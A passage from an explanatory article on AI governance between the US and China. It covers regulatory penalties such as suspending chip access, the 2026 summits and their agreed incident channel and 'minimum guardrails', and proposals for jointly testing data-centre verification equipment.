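For serious violations, a regulator could suspend a company's right to buy chips or carry out large training runs. The seven-year American supply ban on ZTE worked better than a fine, but it was so severe that the US government soon lifted it. A suspension of a few weeks would be easier to impose on a leading AI developer, and in a fast race it could still set the company back significantly.

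National laws regulating companies could also support a treaty, since governments would need them to make companies comply, as China relied on its own law to cut CFC-11 emissions. But these laws would not show whether the government itself was complying. A military data centre could be exempt from all of them, so foreign inspectors would still need access to it.

### Where US–China talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. AI safety talks were one of the main results of their May summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments planned the next exchange for November, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation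 On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The American position then seemed to shift. A few days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But on 11 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to compare methods of testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

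On 19 November, the two presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Public accounts of the talks mention no limits on training, no inspections and no penalties.

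An incident channel is useful but cannot verify a promise, because each government decides what to report. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start by testing monitoring equipment together at a data centre that does no secret work. Daley notes that scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods later used for the nuclear test ban, starting long before governments agreed on the treaty.

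AI experts would have to work much faster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. According to Asia Society, a more immediate obstacle is that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. Until it creates or chooses one, American experts will not know who can approve a joint test.
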